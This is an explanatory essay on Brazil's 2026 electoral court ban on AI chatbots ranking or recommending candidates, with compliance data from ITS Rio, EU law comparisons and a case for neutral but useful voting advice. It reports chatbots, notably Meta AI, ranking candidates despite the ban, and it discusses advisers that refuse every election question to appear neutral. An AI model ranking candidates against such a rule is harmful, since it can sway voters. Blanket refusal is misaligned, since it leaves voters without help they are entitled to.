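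Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) forbids AI providers to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even if a user asks them to. The court approved the rule, *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), unanimously on March 2. It also bans opinions, voting recommendations and any direct or indirect favoritism. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge responsible for the text, wrote that the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide to vote.

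The resolution also requires internet companies to file compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) sets the terms and lists chatbots among the types of service a plan can cover. Mendes's *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (2026) reports that eleven platforms submitted documents, which described ways to avoid recommending votes. But Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026) reports that the court allowed companies to keep data about their AI confidential, which makes the plans harder for outsiders to check.

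The ban had no obvious effect at first. ITS Rio found that the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% in March, before the resolution, to 78% in May. The whole increase came from Meta AI, which went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced the model behind it. The average for the other six chatbots fell from 77% to 74%. ITS Rio asked each chatbot only about a dozen questions, so one answer could change a chatbot's figure by eight or nine points.

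Officials disagreed about how well the chatbots were complying. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) reports that on September 2 a unit of the court told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to suggest candidates. Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reports that prosecutors were investigating the technology companies and asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms.

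The resolution doesn't define ranking, which is part of the difficulty. ITS Rio treats any ordering as a violation because courts haven't settled the question. By that standard, almost every useful answer about an election breaks the rule, so companies have little reason to fix the worst answers first.

Proving a violation may be difficult too. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, a party coalition accused Meta's Brazilian subsidiary of restricting its posts and neglecting duties, some related to an AI tool. Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that Meta had complied late and only partially with interim orders, and supported a fine. Most of the dispute did not concern chatbots, but Bellizze wrote that this fast-track procedure has no room for complex technical evidence, so complainants must have their proof ready from the start. Someone alleging that a chatbot was slanted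 would need an archive of its answers collected before the dispute.

The European Union doesn't seem to have a rule specifically about voting advice from chatbots. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) argues that some uses of AI in elections could be intolerable under that article. Article 5 would be hard to apply to an adviser that makes only true statements. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. This brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside this class if its operator disclaims that intention.

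EU rules on political advertising require platforms to disclose how advertisers targeted an ad. Erikson reports that major platforms responded by refusing political ads in the EU. The rules could cover sponsored content in a chatbot's answer, but an unpaid comparison isn't an ad, even if it is slanted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, so whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how regulators classify the service.

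### Can neutral advice be useful?

Erikson thinks Brazil's ban gives up too much. Chatbots can explain an election at whatever level a voter needs, while older voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. She would let chatbots give advice but require companies to submit to independent audits and have policies against bias and inaccuracy.

A broader objection is that neutrality makes any adviser useless. Telling a voter that one candidate suits her better favors that candidate, so an adviser that may never favor anyone can't help her choose.

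But the adviser only has to be neutral about who the candidates are, and it can still judge how well their records match what the voter wants. The scoring method described earlier is symmetric, independent and uniform, and it names a candidate whenever one score is clearly higher.

An adviser that refuses every question also passes those three tests, so a regulator that used only those tests would reward refusing to answer. Audits should therefore also measure usefulness, for example by checking how often the adviser names the right candidate when a voter's priorities clearly favor one.

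This reply is weaker when a voter can't say what she wants. The adviser then has to choose which issues to raise and how much weight to give each, and the studies of questionnaires found that such choices can change the recommendation. One solution is to show her what the answer depends on. Suppose X is 10 points better for her on taxes and Y is 5 points better on housing. The adviser can tell her that X suits her better unless she cares more than twice as much about housing as about taxes. This leaves the judgment to her, but it takes more thought than many people will give to a race for county assessor.
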